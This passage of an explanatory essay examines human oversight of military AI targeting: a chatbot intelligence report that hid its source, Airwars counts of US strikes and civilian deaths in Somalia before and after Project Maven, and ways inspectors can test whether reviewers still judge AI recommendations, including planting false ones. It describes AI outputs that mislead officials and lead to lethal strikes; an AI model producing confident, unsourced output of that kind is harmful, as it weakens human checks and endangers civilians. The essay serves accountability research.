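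The chatbot's answer became more convincing as it moved up the chain. The analyst could have compared it with the manifest, but whoever read the finished report saw an analyst's assessment and may not have known that it came from a chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source. Requiring a human to approve the boarding would not help much here, because a human-written report misled the people approving it. Attaching the manifest to the report and marking which sentences came from a machine would help more.

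One near miss is not enough to show that human oversight works, although supporters of AI could count this case as a success because somebody caught the error in time. Judging that also requires knowing how many similar errors nobody caught. The stage at which staff catch errors matters too. An error that the analyst finds wastes a few minutes, while one that officials find with aircraft in the air has already got past everyone who should have stopped it.

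### Somalia: counting before and after

Most of this evidence concerns single incidents. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), also published in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Namir Shabibi, working with the casualty monitor Airwars, tried to measure what happened to civilians when the US military introduced AI. Shabibi takes the date of its introduction from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, which reports that Maven's computer vision reached Baledogle, a US special forces base in Somalia, in December 2017. Airwars's records of alleged US strikes in Somalia go back to 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before December 2017 with the two years after.

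Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts. The table's third row follows from the first two.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

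The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The comparison is between about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five). Even if the risk had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would appear by chance roughly one time in four.

The increase in strikes is far too large to be chance, but it may have had causes other than Maven. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Bot Mutiny, citing Shabibi's article, adds that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors. The looser rules applied for about nine months of the earlier period and all of the later one, so a simple comparison of the two periods cannot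 separate their effect from Maven's.

Later figures suggest that policy alone can greatly change the number of strikes. *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026) counts 48 US strikes during Joe Biden's four years in office and at least 207 in the first 18 months or so of Trump's second term. The rate rose from about one a month to more than eleven, although the US military had Maven under both presidents.

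The counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that other forces also bomb Somalia, and that using broad criteria can mean counting their strikes as American. Using narrow criteria can mean missing American strikes, because the United States has sometimes passed off its own covert strikes as someone else's.

To show that Maven caused harm, a researcher would need to know which strikes used it, and could then compare strikes with and without AI in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. If the military had introduced the software at some bases earlier than at others, comparing those bases would also be fair. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi acknowledges that this makes it nearly impossible to draw significant conclusions. The lack of disclosure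 also makes it hard to verify what Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept, that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

Shabibi also describes one strike in which the software's part is fairly clear. During the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed near the Syrian village of Barisha. The ground commander then called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

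If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. A person then decided, in the middle of a raid, that the vehicle was a threat, though nobody had been watching it a moment before. Detection software can therefore lead to a bad strike even if it scores perfectly on a detection test. Testers would have to measure how often commanders attack things they know about only because the software found them, and how often they are right to do so.

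### Signs that approval has become a formality

Outsiders cannot inspect the logs from any of these campaigns, but an armed force can inspect its own. The inspectors should not report to the commander who set the pace, who has the most to lose from their findings.

If a unit refuses almost none of the software's recommendations, its reviewers may no longer be judging them. If the software is wrong in 3% of cases and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, they should refuse an average of at least 21 recommendations in every 1,000. Even a unit that had refused none out of 150 would be suspicious, because at those rates this would happen only about 4% of the time. To check, inspectors need a record of every recommendation the software made, including those that staff amended, withdrew or never opened, and an independent estimate of how often it is wrong.

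The refusal rate may be low even when people are exercising judgement, because analysts remove the bad targets before an officer sees them or the officer asks for changes instead of refusing. A healthy-looking rate can also hide useless reviews. If 30 in every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who catches 70% of the errors and wrongly refuses 5% of the sound recommendations refuses about 7% overall. Another who refuses 7% at random, perhaps to satisfy an inspector, has the same rate but catches only about two of the 30 errors instead of 21. To tell the two reviewers apart, inspectors must know which recommendations were wrong.

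One sign that people may have stopped judging is **a lack of assessment after strikes**. Without assessments, nobody can learn the software's real error rate, and the other signs become hard to interpret. According to +972's sources, the Israeli army stopped its usual damage assessments for junior militants it had marked with AI, to save time. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes by early December but had stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The command may still make them in private, so its silence suggests a problem with accountability but doesn't prove that nobody checks.

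Inspectors need to know who and what was at the site, from a source other than the one that picked the target. Maven assesses damage as well as generating targets, and inspectors can't tell from a report that a building has collapsed whether it was the right building. Complaints are a poor way to find mistakes, because people in remote places may have nobody to complain to. Inspecting a random sample of strikes is better, though even a fairly large sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If inspectors examine 100 strikes and find three on wrong targets, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

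Counts of civilian deaths also depend on the standard of proof. For Somalia, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, while US forces have confirmed five. Some of that difference must come from what each side accepts as evidence. Thorough official reviews can also produce large numbers. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Pentagon report, required by Congress, that accepted more than 140 civilian deaths in Yemen in 2025. A force that investigates properly will therefore look worse at first than one that does not, and Congress or a defence ministry should be careful not to punish it for that.

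An average review time can hide whether an officer spends longer on harder cases. Two officers could each average six minutes per case on the earlier mix of 900 vehicles in the open and 100 under covers. One might spend two minutes on each open vehicle and 42 on each covered one, while the other spends six minutes on every vehicle, which is too long for the easy cases and too short for the hard ones. Inspectors need to know when the officer opened each file and each source, and they need a difficulty rating from someone who has not seen those times.

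A long review may only mean that the officer took a phone call with the file open. A short one may be sound if analysts checked the target properly a week before, or if an experienced officer recognised it at once. If officers learn that inspectors time them, some will simply wait before they click. The list of sources opened is harder to fake, so inspectors should check that as well as the time. Review time would probably not have exposed the failure at Minab, where staff could have spent an hour rereading the same old entry.

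If an officer's written reason for approval repeats the software's summary, the officer may have added nothing. Inspectors can compare the two texts automatically, but overlap alone is weak evidence because two correct descriptions of the same launcher will share many words. Forms with fixed answers produce identical reasons however carefully the officer thought. An officer can also remove the overlap without further thought by asking a language model to rephrase the summary.

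A reason is better evidence of judgement if it includes a fact that was not in the recommendation, such as a patrol's report or the date of a photograph. Inspectors could also take a random sample of approvals and ask what would have made the officer refuse. In the case of the ship, a good answer would have been "a manifest that lists something else", and giving that answer would have prompted the officer to check the manifest.

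The most direct test of whether reviewers are still judging is to plant false recommendations and count how many they approve, because the inspectors know the right answer. A headquarters could insert one in every 200 recommendations, which at 1,000 recommendations a day would give 60 results in 12 days. The inspectors need a secret list of the planted cases and a lock that stops any of them from reaching a weapon after approval. Planting errors in a live system is risky, so they should test the lock first, and stop planting on days when the staff is already short of time. For strikes, it may be wiser to run the test on a copy of the system, although reviewers who know that nothing is at stake may behave differently.

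Planted errors give misleading results when they are easier to spot than real ones, or when staff warn each other about them. The score for each kind of error matters more than the overall score. Suppose reviewers catch 19 of 20 lorries that the software has labelled as launchers, 15 of 20 reports that contradict their own source, and 1 of 20 buildings whose database entry is out of date. Their overall score is 58%, but more training is probably not the remedy. They evidently can spot errors when the evidence is in front of them, and they miss the buildings because nothing on the screen shows how old the entry is.
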